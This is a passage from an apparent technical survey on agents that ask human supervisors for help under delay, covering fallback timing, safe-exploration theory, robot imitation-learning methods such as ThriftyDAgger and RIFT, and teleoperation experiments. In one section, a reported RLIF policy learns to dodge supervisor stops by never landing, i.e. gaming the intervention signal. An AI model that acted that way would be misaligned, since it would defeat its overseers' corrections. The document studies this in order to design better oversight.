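The time the fallback must last then depends on how quickly long delays become rare. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the probability of a delay longer than w is e^(−w/m), so w must be m ln(U/δ), or about 11.5 mean delays. But queues and breakdowns can produce much heavier tails. If every answer takes at least c steps and the probability of a delay longer than w is (c/w)², then w must be c√(U/δ), or about 316 times c.

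| Queries for guidance | Largest allowed P(τ > w), for a total risk of 1% | Exponential delays: w in mean delays | Inverse-square tail: w in multiples of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 in 10,000 | 8 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 10,000 |

The average delay is a poor guide to safety. With c = 50, delays with the inverse-square tail average 100 steps. An agent that could wait indefinitely would lose about 10% of the horizon, the same as with exponential delays of the same average. But the fallback would have to last about 15,800 steps, compared with 1,150 for the exponential delays.

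A small share of difficult cases can have the same effect. Suppose 99% of queries have exponential delays with mean m, but 1% fall in a surge, when the mean is 10m. The overall mean rises by only 9%. But if the fallback lasts w = 11.5m, about a third of the answers during the surge arrive too late, so the fallback expires in about three of every 1,000 queries. To bring the total risk back to 1%, the fallback has to last 69m. Agents ask for guidance in unfamiliar states, which may be when many other agents also need help, so delays measured on routine queries could give a badly misleading estimate of P(τ > w).

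The designers also can't easily check the tail of the delay distribution by observation. To show with 95% confidence that at most one delay in 100,000 exceeds w, they would have to observe about 300,000 independent delays with none above w. The agent sends only 1,000 queries for guidance in the whole run. In practice, designers would have to combine data from many agents, guarantee a response time by contract or engineering, or build a fallback with no fixed time limit.

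Making a reasonable guess when the fallback expires helps the agent only a little. If half of its guesses are right, P(τ > w) can be twice as high, but with exponential delays this only reduces w from 11.5 to 10.8 mean delays.

### A state that drifts while the agent waits

Waiting may be safe without keeping the state fixed. A boat that cuts its engine to wait for advice may drift with the current. Suppose the state moves by at most a distance v per step while the agent waits, and the agent then carries out the answer it asked for τ steps earlier. The answer is for a state up to vτ away, so by local generalization it adds at most Lvτ to the risk. Over all U queries for guidance, drift adds at most

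$$L\,v\,\tau\,U$$

Suppose the state is a boat's position, in kilometres, on a one-kilometre stretch of water, and L is 1. For drift to add no more than 1% to the total risk over 1,000 queries, vτ must be at most 0.00001, so the boat may drift at most one centimetre per query. This is a hundredth of ε, which is one metre here. The limit on drift is tighter because drift can matter every time the agent asks, whereas a difference of ε in a familiar state matters only on the R steps where the agent's proposal is wrong.

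The drift bound goes to zero only if vτ, the drift speed times the delay, shrinks faster than T^(−n/(n+1)), where T is the horizon. A fixed drift speed and delay, however small, therefore can't preserve the guarantee over ever longer horizons. The condition is less strict if the state wanders at random instead of moving in one direction, because the typical distance then grows as √τ. During a delay of 100 steps, the state moves about as far as it would in 10 steps of steady drift.

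The agent can reduce this risk by comparing the late answer, when it arrives, with a fresh proposal for its present state. It acts if the two agree and asks again if they don't. The agent then acts wrongly only when its own proposal is wrong, so drift adds at most LvτR. With R at 132 for a delay of 100 steps, the boat may drift about 8 centimetres per query instead of 1. However, the agent may ask many more questions, and if the boat keeps crossing a line where the right action changes, the agent may never get an answer that agrees with its proposal.

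Either way, the late answer can still serve as a label, because the query records the state it was meant for. When a person intervenes on their own initiative, no query marks where the trouble began. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* points out that when interventions come late, the learner must consider a much longer window of possibly bad actions. Some actions in that window may be safe, and some unsafe actions occur in runs where nobody intervenes. Its proposed method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, uses the times and places of interventions to improve what the robot learns from them.

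### Mentors who take over the action

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter and the delegative agent of Kosoy hand the action itself over to the mentor, rather than receiving advice and then acting on it. If the mentor is late, the agent still does something in the meantime, even if it only stands still, and neither safety proof covers what it does.

The pessimistic agent needs a prompt mentor only when every plan it has, including waiting, has a worst-case value of zero. Any assurance that waiting is safe must then come from the designers. If the agent defers only because the mentor's policy looks better, its own plan still has a positive worst-case value, so the safety theorem covers that plan. If the mentor is absent, the agent can follow that plan and lose only a chance to learn.

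Kosoy's algorithm contains a partial substitute for a late mentor. If the agent discards its current hypothesis partway through an interval, it looks for an action that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates only if there is none. An agent whose mentor is late could use the same rule, though it would learn nothing about the mentor. The rule fails in Kosoy's example of a trap, which closely resembles Heaven or Hell. The mentor never takes the action that leads to the trap, but which action that is depends on the hypothesis, so neither action passes the test. If the agent has to act at once, it falls into the trap half the time.

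When the delegative agent can wait safely, it loses little time, at least if its list of hypotheses is short. The number of delegations is of order T^(1/4), where T is the effective horizon, so regret stays sublinear if the delay grows more slowly than T^(3/4), up to logarithms. With T at a million steps and constants set to 1, about 32 delegations with a delay of 100 steps each take up 0.3% of the horizon. But with N = 100 hypotheses, a factor of N^(3/2) raises the bound to about 32,000 delegations, and waiting for all of them would take longer than the horizon. The pessimistic agent's probability of deferring goes to zero, so with a fixed delay the share of time it spends waiting also goes to zero, but there is no bound on its total waiting time.

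That missing number matters more when the fallback can expire. If delays are exponential, the delegative agent's fallback has to last about 8 mean delays with 32 delegations and about 15 with 32,000. No such figure exists for the pessimistic agent. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and prove that the situation in which every plan is worth zero then occurs only finitely often, but they don't say how many times. The designers could instead allow a smaller risk at each successive query, δ/(j(j + 1)) for query j. These risks add up to at most δ however many queries there are, but the fallback has to last longer each time. With δ = 1% and exponential delays, it must last about 5.3 mean delays at the first query and 18.4 at the thousandth.

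Handing control to the mentor can avoid the problem of drift, because a mentor who takes over late but sees the present state chooses an action that fits it. If the mentor sees an old image, neither model limits the harm. Neither assumes that similar states call for similar actions, so an action that is safe in one state may lead into a trap in the next.

An outdated action can also corrupt what the delegative agent learns. Suppose the mentor, looking at an old image, takes an action that it would never take in the present state. The true hypothesis gives that action zero probability, so the agent discards that hypothesis. It may then conclude that the action is safe and take it without the mentor the next time it reaches that state. To prevent this, the agent needs to know which image the mentor was looking at, so it can match the action to the right state.

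## Experiments with robots that decide when to call a supervisor

Most robotics research on agents that ask for help uses interactive imitation learning, in which a robot acts, a person corrects it, and the robot retrains on the corrections. The experiments measure how often the robot needs a person's help, how much work that help takes, and how well the robot then does its task.

### From labels to takeovers

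The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which a robot fits a policy to recorded demonstrations. A small error can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where a larger error is likely. If the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, it will leave the path in 63% of 100-step runs.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels states the robot reaches with the right action, and the robot retrains on all the data so far. The robot carries out the expert's actions only some of the time, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* explains. The expert therefore mainly provides labels, which could arrive the next day, but DAgger does not stop the robot from crashing in the meantime.

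In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert can take full control of the robot at any time. The expert's actions while in control also serve as labels for training the robot. The method is human-gated, meaning that the expert decides when to intervene, so the expert must watch the robot constantly. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to call the expert, who can do other work until then.

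### Rules for calling

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes how the rules for calling a supervisor developed. SafeDAgger (2017) trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold, and the robot calls if it would. The robot uses the same threshold to take control back, so control can pass back and forth many times.

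EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several neural networks on different samples of the demonstrations, and the robot calls its supervisor when the networks' proposed actions vary too much. The networks usually agree in situations like those in the data and disagree elsewhere, so the variance indicates how unfamiliar a situation is. The selective learners discussed earlier also ask where their candidate policies disagree.

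LazyDAgger (2021) uses two thresholds to reduce switching between robot and supervisor control. The robot calls the supervisor when the predicted difference between their actions exceeds the higher threshold. Once the supervisor is acting, the robot can measure the actual difference, and it takes control back only when this falls below the lower threshold. In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, the lower threshold was a quarter of the higher.

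ThriftyDAgger adds a measure of risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult. Threading a ring over a peg, for example, leaves little room for error however often the robot has practised it. The robot estimates its probability of completing the task and calls the supervisor if either the novelty of the situation or the estimated risk of failure is too high. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1%, and the robot sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states it has visited exceed it. The robot takes back control only when its actions are close to the supervisor's and its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

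### What ThriftyDAgger's tests measured

The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. Hoque and colleagues then tested the robots in 100 runs without a supervisor and 20 runs with one.

| Method | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control | Success alone | Success with help |
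|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Behaviour cloning, with 45 demonstrations and no corrections, succeeded in 24% of runs. ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49% without either the novelty rule or the risk rule.

The 1% budget limits how often the robot calls but not how long a takeover lasts. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers averaged 49 steps, so a person controlled the robot for about 42% of its training. As a result, ThriftyDAgger received more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger, which may partly explain its higher success rate.

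Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where C is the number of takeovers, L the time lost in switching and I the number of actions per takeover. With the totals above, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger only if each switch costs the person more than about ten actions' worth of time. It is always more of a burden than LazyDAgger, which had almost the same number of takeovers but much shorter ones.

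In this formula, the latency L represents only the time the person loses. The delay doesn't endanger the robot, because the simulator pauses during a takeover until the person presses a key.

The results were less clear on other tasks. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52% of runs and HG-DAgger in 56%. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs without a supervisor, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a supervisor available, both succeeded in all 15.

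Ten people aged 18 to 37 also took part in a user study, each supervising three simulated robots for 350 steps per method. With the robot-gated methods, this took about ten minutes, and participants played a card-matching game between calls. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and robots that called while the person was busy waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and could not play.

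| Method | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Participants reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger, where they had to keep track of three robots at once, and with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them often. The study is good evidence that fewer, longer takeovers are easier on a person who has other work. It is weaker evidence about someone who gets one call in an eight-hour shift, because these participants received a call about once a minute.

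The study also includes a real delay. With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots together stood idle for about 77 steps over eight calls, or roughly ten steps per call. The delay did no harm beyond lost time because an arm holding a ring can wait indefinitely.

### A few supervisors for many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot in a large fleet a priority score at every step and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A supervisor who takes over a robot must stay for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. All the robots share one policy, so a correction to one improves the whole fleet.

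The preferred scoring rule, C.U.R., sends the supervisor first to robots that have failed and cannot continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, and then to robots likely to fail soon. Early in training, the rule skips failed robots, because a supervisor who is constantly picking up fallen robots has no time to teach them to walk.

In simulation, ten fully trained programs supervised 100 robots for 10,000 steps. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Hoque and colleagues found that the fleet earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervisor time under C.U.R. as under the other rules.

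A follow-up test of the trained policies shows a smaller advantage. The robots ran for another 10,000 steps, and supervisors only reset those that had failed. On the two-legged task, robots trained under C.U.R. had 771 successes and 289 falls. Robots trained with a similar amount of help, given at random, had 746 successes and 340 falls, while those trained only on demonstrations had no successes and almost 12,000 falls. On the cube task, random help produced the better policy, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. Getting help seems to have mattered more to the quality of the final policy than which robots got it.

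The number of supervisors also mattered. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. A reset takes five steps, so one supervisor can perform at most 2,000 in 10,000 steps, or 20 per robot. When requests arrive faster than supervisors can handle them, the queue grows without limit. Going from 25 supervisors to 50 made little difference.

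Hoque and colleagues also tested four real robot arms that pushed a cube around a table, with two people helping over the internet. C.U.R. did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which leaves the robot uncertain which one to make. It may then call for help it doesn't need, since any of them would do.

In this model, if every supervisor is busy, a robot at risk keeps following its own policy, and if it fails, it stays idle until someone resets it. However, the model has no network delay, and supervisors switch between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly.

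### Rules that change as the robot learns

With a fixed threshold, a robot can fail to call its supervisor when it needs help, or call when it doesn't. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show driving-simulator examples of both errors in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. When the car in front suddenly turned right, a human supervisor saw the need to intervene, but the variance between the robot's networks stayed below the threshold. On a curve that the robot could already handle, the variance was above the threshold, so the robot called.

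AIM, a method by Cai and colleagues, first lets a person supervise the robot and decide when to take over, then trains a function to predict when that person would step in. In each state, the function's target is −1 for the person's own action and +1 for the robot's action if it differs clearly from the person's. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions differ, so it calls for help less often. The training also passes high values back to earlier states, which lets the robot call before it makes a mistake. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human takeover cost and learning efficiency.

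Other researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method for building intervals that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* uses it to meet a chosen query rate. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use it to adjust the robot's uncertainty while it works. The robot puts an interval around its proposed action and asks for help when the interval is too wide. Each time it sees the person's action, it changes the interval's half-width q:

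$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Here err is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, η is the step size, and p is the probability of seeing the person's action at that step. If α is 0.1, η is 1 centimetre and p is 1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 centimetres on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.1. If the robot sees only one action in ten, it makes each change ten times as large. Bandit algorithms correct for missing labels in the same way.

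In one test, a robot arm learned to wipe away a drawn line with a straight stroke, and then the person teaching it switched to a zigzag. The robot's intervals widened, so it asked for help more often and learned the new stroke faster than with EnsembleDAgger.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, whatever the data, though they point out that real deployments are finite. The target α is also an average, which is a problem for safety because a robot that is wrong on 10% of steps meets a 10% target even if those are exactly the dangerous steps.

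### Why late rescue teaches recovery

All these robot-gated methods assume that the person acts correctly and in time once in control. Zhu, Meger and Dudek drop the assumption about timing in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. Their setting is human-gated, as in HG-DAgger. They assume that the supervisor takes over when the errors of the last few dozen steps add up to more than the supervisor's tolerance, which is higher for a distracted supervisor than for an attentive one.

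People cannot state their tolerance as an exact number, but they usually know afterwards how late they were. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked the supervisors to rate each intervention on a four-level scale:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation from the best path.
2. It had made a significant mistake, for instance one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
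4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to save the run.

The delays arose naturally. Supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the robot would correct it.

As in the earlier example of the robot and the tree, a late rescue doesn't show how to stay on course. HG-DAgger can't fill this gap because it trains the robot only on the steps when the supervisor is in control. Suppose a car tends to drift to the left and the supervisor takes over only when it is a metre off course. The data then cover how to steer back from a metre away, but not what to do when the car first begins to drift. The supervisor does pass through smaller deviations on the way back, but by then the car is already pointing towards the centre of the lane. After retraining, the car still drifts out to a metre before correcting itself,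 and each time it may hit something before it starts to recover.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated humanoid robot, which is too difficult for a person to control, so a trained policy played the supervisor. They gave HG-DAgger three datasets of equal size that differed only in the average delay:

| Method and data | Reward | Termination measure |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, low delay | 4,165 | 2.14 |
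| HG-DAgger, average delay | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| HG-DAgger, high delay | 3,343 | 6.69 |
| LfDI, high delay | 3,863 | 3.99 |

A lower termination measure is better, though Zhu and colleagues give no unit for it. Most of the rewards have a standard deviation of about 300, so the difference between low and high delay is clear, but the differences between intermediate delays are less certain.

The last row is for the paper's own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), which recovers a little over 60% of the reward lost to delay. LfDI learns a cost for each action by comparing short stretches of driving or walking. A stretch that led to a level 3 intervention must contain more error than one in which a supervisor with a level 2 tolerance did not step in. From many such comparisons, LfDI infers which actions led to interventions, including those taken well before the supervisor reacted.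 The robot then learns to imitate the supervisor where it has the supervisor's actions and to keep the cost low everywhere else.

People supervised the three simulated driving tasks. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many took part.

| Task | Runs that ended early, HG-DAgger | Runs that ended early, LfDI | Performance, HG-DAgger | Performance, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% | Distance 510 | Distance 928 |
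| Roundabout | 36% | 24% | 61% completed | 72% completed |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% | 52% completed | 51% completed |

A run ends early if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. The highway result is the most impressive, but it also used the most data, over 2,200 interventions. An older method that treats only the last steps before an intervention as bad did worst on the highway, where all its runs ended early. When supervisors intervene late, some mistakes come before those steps, and the method labels them as good driving.

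LfDI also learned from extra runs with nobody supervising, in which every crash counted as level 4. Without these runs, 50% of its highway runs ended early instead of 34%. Part of its advantage therefore comes from letting the car crash, which does no harm in a simulator. The supervisors' ratings also helped, since 58% of highway runs ended early when Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the tolerance they had asked the supervisors to aim for.

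### Learning from the stop alone

A supervisor may also only press an emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study what a robot can learn from these stops. An earlier method, RLIF, gives the robot a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. In a game where a spacecraft has to land, the simulated supervisor stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. The spacecraft trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

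Pronovost and colleagues explain this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the policies that the supervisor stops least often make up one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, the best policy. If the supervisor stops only one disastrous action, the face is large and includes many useless policies.

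Their method, RIFT, chooses among these policies by staying close to the one the robot started with, π₀, which already has some idea of the task. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where φ is the probability of a stop, D measures how much the new policy π differs from π₀ in a state, γ is the discount factor and ω sets how much that difference counts.

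RIFT coped well with late stops. In the landing game, 99% of its test runs succeeded whether stops were immediate or all came 64 steps late, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 2%. HG-DAgger's losses on the humanoid are compatible with this result because the two methods use an intervention differently. HG-DAgger copies the rescue, so a late rescue teaches it the wrong part of the task. RIFT learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a stop, regardless of how the supervisor would have rescued the robot, and it can trace those causes back over many steps.

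RIFT also tolerated missed stops, succeeding in 95% of test runs even when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for one. The misses were random and independent, so the supervisor still caught some of the bad behaviour over millions of training steps. A supervisor who always missed the same kind of danger would provide no signal about it.

A stop that comes 64 steps late serves only as a label. If the spacecraft crashed before the stop was due, the simulator recorded the stop on the last step and started a new game. The 99% figure is for the trained policy, tested without a supervisor, and excludes crashes during the 2.5 million steps of training.

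### Failures that reset and supervisors who do not come

These experiments can compare methods by how much work they give the supervisor and how often the robot succeeds at the tested tasks, but they cannot show that a catastrophe is rare, because none of the failures in them is a catastrophe in the sense of the theorems. A fallen robot gets up after five steps, a crashed car reappears at the start of the road, and a failed peg insertion wastes one run.

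There were also far too few runs. At 95% confidence, ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes in 20 supervised runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the 15 out of 15 on the surgical robot with a rate of up to 18%. The calculations in the previous section allowed at most one late answer in 100,000.

The studies also differ in what happens when the supervisor is late or absent:

| Study | Late help | No help |
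|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger user study | Robots wait in a queue, safely | Not tested |
| Fleet-DAgger | Robots at risk keep acting until someone is free | Possible whenever all supervisors are busy |
| AIM | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* | Not modelled | Only on steps when the robot has not asked |
| *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* | Up to and after the crash | Extra runs without a supervisor |
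| *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* | Up to 64 steps | Stops missed at random |

The two most detailed studies of lateness, in the last two rows, are not robot-gated. Their robots never ask for help, so they can't slow down or stop when no answer comes. In the robot-gated studies, a robot that gets no answer either waits where waiting is harmless or carries on as if it had not called. None of the six studies tests a robot that calls, switches to a fallback policy that is safe for only a limited time, and has to cope when that time runs out.

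## Laboratory studies of remote control with time delay

Since the early 1960s, engineers have measured how much delayed feedback hurts performance when a person controls a distant machine. The roles differ from those in the theorems, because the person starts every exchange and the machine never asks for help. But the experiments show how people cope when they have to act on old information, as a mentor on a slow connection does.

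### Moving and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay affects the time operators need to grasp a small block with a remote hand. The delays were 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds, and the hand could only move in two directions and open or close its jaws. The difficulty of such a task depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to the target to the permitted error. In base 2, moving 32 centimetres to within 1 centimetre has a difficulty of 5, and halving the permitted error raises it to 6.

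Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested operators on simple and complex tasks and found that most of them adopted, without instruction, a strategy engineers call "move and wait". They made a move, waited until the screen showed where the hand had ended up, and then made the next move. This keeps the work accurate because the operator always decides from a picture that matches the present state. The agent that holds still until its mentor answers uses the same strategy.

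The strategy also makes completion times predictable. If a task takes t₀ seconds without delay and the operator has to wait N times, then approximately

$$t = t_0 + N(\tau + r)$$

where τ is the round-trip delay in seconds and r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Suppose a task takes 6 seconds without delay and requires 14 waits. With a delay of 1 second it takes 6 + 14 × 1.2 = 22.8 seconds, and with a delay of 3.5 seconds it takes 57.8. Ferrell could make such predictions from data collected without any delay, because the number of waits depends on the task.

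Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more capable arm that copied the position and angle of the operator's hand. He ran video tape from one recorder to another so that the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and there were 360 trials in all.

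Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found, partly because each wait adds at least 3.5 seconds. The sample was small, with only three students. The more informative result is that all three began alternating between moving and waiting without anyone suggesting it.

The delay did the most harm when the task needed precision. Carrying an object across the table took only a few large moves, but lining it up took many small ones, each followed by a wait. Without delay, the students had also learned to judge depth on the flat screen by wiggling the object around its target until it looked right. They could no longer do this with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

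Waiting was itself a problem because the students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could shift it enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black therefore recommended a brake to lock the arm during each wait. Like the drifting boat in an earlier section, the arm moved while the operator was waiting for information about its earlier position.

### Why continuous correction goes wrong

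An operator who doesn't wait to see the result of each correction may correct the same error several times. Suppose a remote hand is 10 centimetres to the right of its target. At each step the operator moves it left or right by the full error on the screen, but the screen shows where the hand was two steps ago. The first correction brings the hand exactly to the target. The screen still shows an error of 10 centimetres for the next two steps, so the operator moves the hand to 10 and then 20 centimetres left of the target. The operator corrects that error too late as well, so the hand swings back to 40 centimetres on the right, and the swings keep growing.

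Smaller corrections prevent this. If x_t is the error at step t and the operator corrects a fraction k of the error on the screen, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,x_{t-\tau}$$

and the error dies out only if k is between zero and 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)). The limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten. An operator who corrects continuously under a long delay therefore has to correct very gently, which is too slow if the target moves. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes this as a limit on bandwidth, meaning how fast a disturbance can change before the operator can no longer follow it. A tracking experiment with a human operator agreed with the analysis.

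Force feedback makes the problem worse. Many remote arms push back on the operator's hand when the remote hand touches something, which helps if the push arrives immediately. If it arrives half a second late, it moves the operator's hand when the remote hand may already be somewhere else, and the system sends that movement to the arm as a new command. An operator can wait for a late picture to catch up, but a late push moves their hand even if they are waiting.

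*Performance limitations of bilateral force reflection imposed by operator dynamic characteristics* models a control loop in which the operator feels the forces acting on the remote hand. Its stability depends on the delay, the stiffness of whatever the remote hand touches, and how the operator's arm responds to being pushed. Measurements showed that people have only a limited ability to adjust their arms as the model requires, so the designer has to limit how strongly the system reflects forces.

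Black had switched off force feedback, so his students sometimes pressed the remote hand against the table without noticing. They then spent several cycles of moving and waiting before they found out why it was stuck. He suggested showing the force on a screen, which would inform the operator without pushing on their hand.

### A guarantee based on energy

In 1989 Anderson and Spong proposed a way to keep force feedback stable under delay. Their approach relies on passivity, the property of a device that never gives out more energy than it has taken in. A spring is passive, but a motor with a power supply may not be. If the operator, the connection and the remote surroundings are all passive, the whole system can't produce the growing oscillations described above.

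Sending force and velocity directly over a delayed connection can break this rule, because the force at one end and the velocity at the other then belong to different moments. The solution is to send combinations of the two. If F is the force, v the velocity and b a constant that the designer chooses, the two signals are

$$u=\frac{F+bv}{\sqrt{2b}},\qquad w=\frac{F-bv}{\sqrt{2b}}$$

The operator's side sends u and the remote side returns w. The power entering the connection is Fv = (u² − w²)/2, so each signal carries its own energy. A delay only stores that energy temporarily. The connection is therefore passive for any constant delay, and the designer does not need to know its length. The guarantee can fail if the delay grows during operation, because this stretches the signal, which can then deliver more energy than the sender put in.

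The drawback is that the remote world feels wrong to the operator. In the simplest version, with slow movements and a one-way delay of d seconds, moving the remote hand through empty air feels like moving an extra mass of bd, and a rigid wall feels like a spring of stiffness b/d. If b is 10 newton-seconds per metre and d is 0.5 seconds, the extra mass is 5 kilograms, and pushing against the wall with 10 newtons moves the operator's handle half a metre. A larger b makes the wall feel harder but the hand heavier. Reducing the delay to 0.05 seconds lowers the extra mass to half a kilogram and the handle's movement to 5 centimetres.

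Stability in this sense is also a much weaker property than safety as the earlier theorems define it. A passive system won't develop growing oscillations, but it will still carry out a late command that has become dangerous.

### Sending goals instead of movements

The completion-time formula suggests another solution: reduce the number of waits by letting the operator send larger pieces of the task at once. Ferrell and Sheridan developed this argument in IEEE Spectrum (1967). They gave the average round-trip delay to a manipulator on the Moon as 2.6 seconds and the minimum for one on Mars as 188 seconds. The task with 14 waits would take about 45 seconds on the Moon and at least 44 minutes on Mars.

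They called the arrangement supervisory control. A computer at the remote site reads the sensors, makes routine decisions and works towards a nearby goal. The operator sets the goals in sequence, adjusts how the machine works and takes over directly if necessary. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places supervisory control at one end of a spectrum and direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, at the other.

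A remote machine can react to contact without waiting for the operator. A programming language from one laboratory let an operator tell a mechanical hand to move in some direction until a touch sensor responded or it had gone a certain distance, with the next instruction depending on what had stopped it. A mentor could write similar small conditional plans for an agent that will receive them late.

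The operator also makes planning easier for the machine. In one example, a machine has to move block A to a new position, but block B is in the way. If the jaws and both blocks can each be in any of 100 positions and the jaws can be open or closed, the machine has to consider 2 million states to plan the whole task. An operator who sees that B should move first can divide the task into two parts with only 20,000 states each.

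People don't automatically make good use of programs that do part of a task for them. In an experiment by S. G. McCandlish, described in the IEEE Spectrum article, practised operators of a simulated hand could call such programs, for example to centre a block over a hole. At first this didn't reduce the number of commands, because the operators became less efficient at the parts they still did by hand, but the number eventually fell. When a program was unreliable, operators often turned on the display to check that it was still working, which used up some of the time the program was meant to save.

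Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be fastest at short delays and greater reliance on the machine to become worthwhile as delays grow. Their graph of this relationship was a sketch that was not based on measurements. A later report, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, found in a preliminary evaluation that operators finished tasks faster when they shared control with a computer than when they used manual control, and that they preferred shared control.

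### Predicting the picture

The operator can also work from a predictive display, which draws a computer model of the remote arm over the delayed video (Sheridan, 1984). The model responds to the controls immediately and shows where the arm will be when the command reaches it. The arm in the video follows one round-trip delay later, and if the operator stops for that long, the two images coincide. This is the forward simulation described in an earlier section, except that a person chooses the actions.

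Sheridan reports that, for delays of 1 to 3 seconds, the display reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" on a variety of tasks. A reduction of more than 100% is impossible, so the percentages may be relative to the shorter time, with the display. If so, the display reduced completion times by about 33% to 60%, which is a large benefit, but the wording leaves its size uncertain.

*Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* combines prediction with supervisory control. The operator works on a graphical simulation, and the system also uses robot programming to work around the delay. Its intended uses include space work and undersea work, where signals travel as sound and delays are considerable.

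The accuracy of a prediction depends on the model behind it. A computer can predict where an arm will go much more reliably than whether a block will slip out of the arm's jaws. If the block does slip, the operator finds out one delay later and may by then have sent several commands that assume the arm is still holding it.

### At what delay performance suffers

Remote surgery has provided many of the measurements at shorter delays. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a connection with a delay of 155 milliseconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reviews this operation and several experiments:

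| Test | Delays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons operating on a pig | 20 to 551 ms | Surgeons judged 330 ms to be the limit of safety, but the study gave no statistics on performance |
| Surgeons practising two-handed tasks | Up to 500 ms | They completed every task, but took longer and made more errors at longer delays |
| Eight people doing four manual tasks | 0 to 600 ms | No significant slowing when delays rose step by step; slower work when delays came in random order |
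| Three people moving blocks | 0, 250 and 500 ms | Times rose with delay, though not significantly for one person between 0 and 250 ms |

The third row shows how practice can hide the effect of delay. If the delay increases with each trial, people get better at the task as it gets harder.

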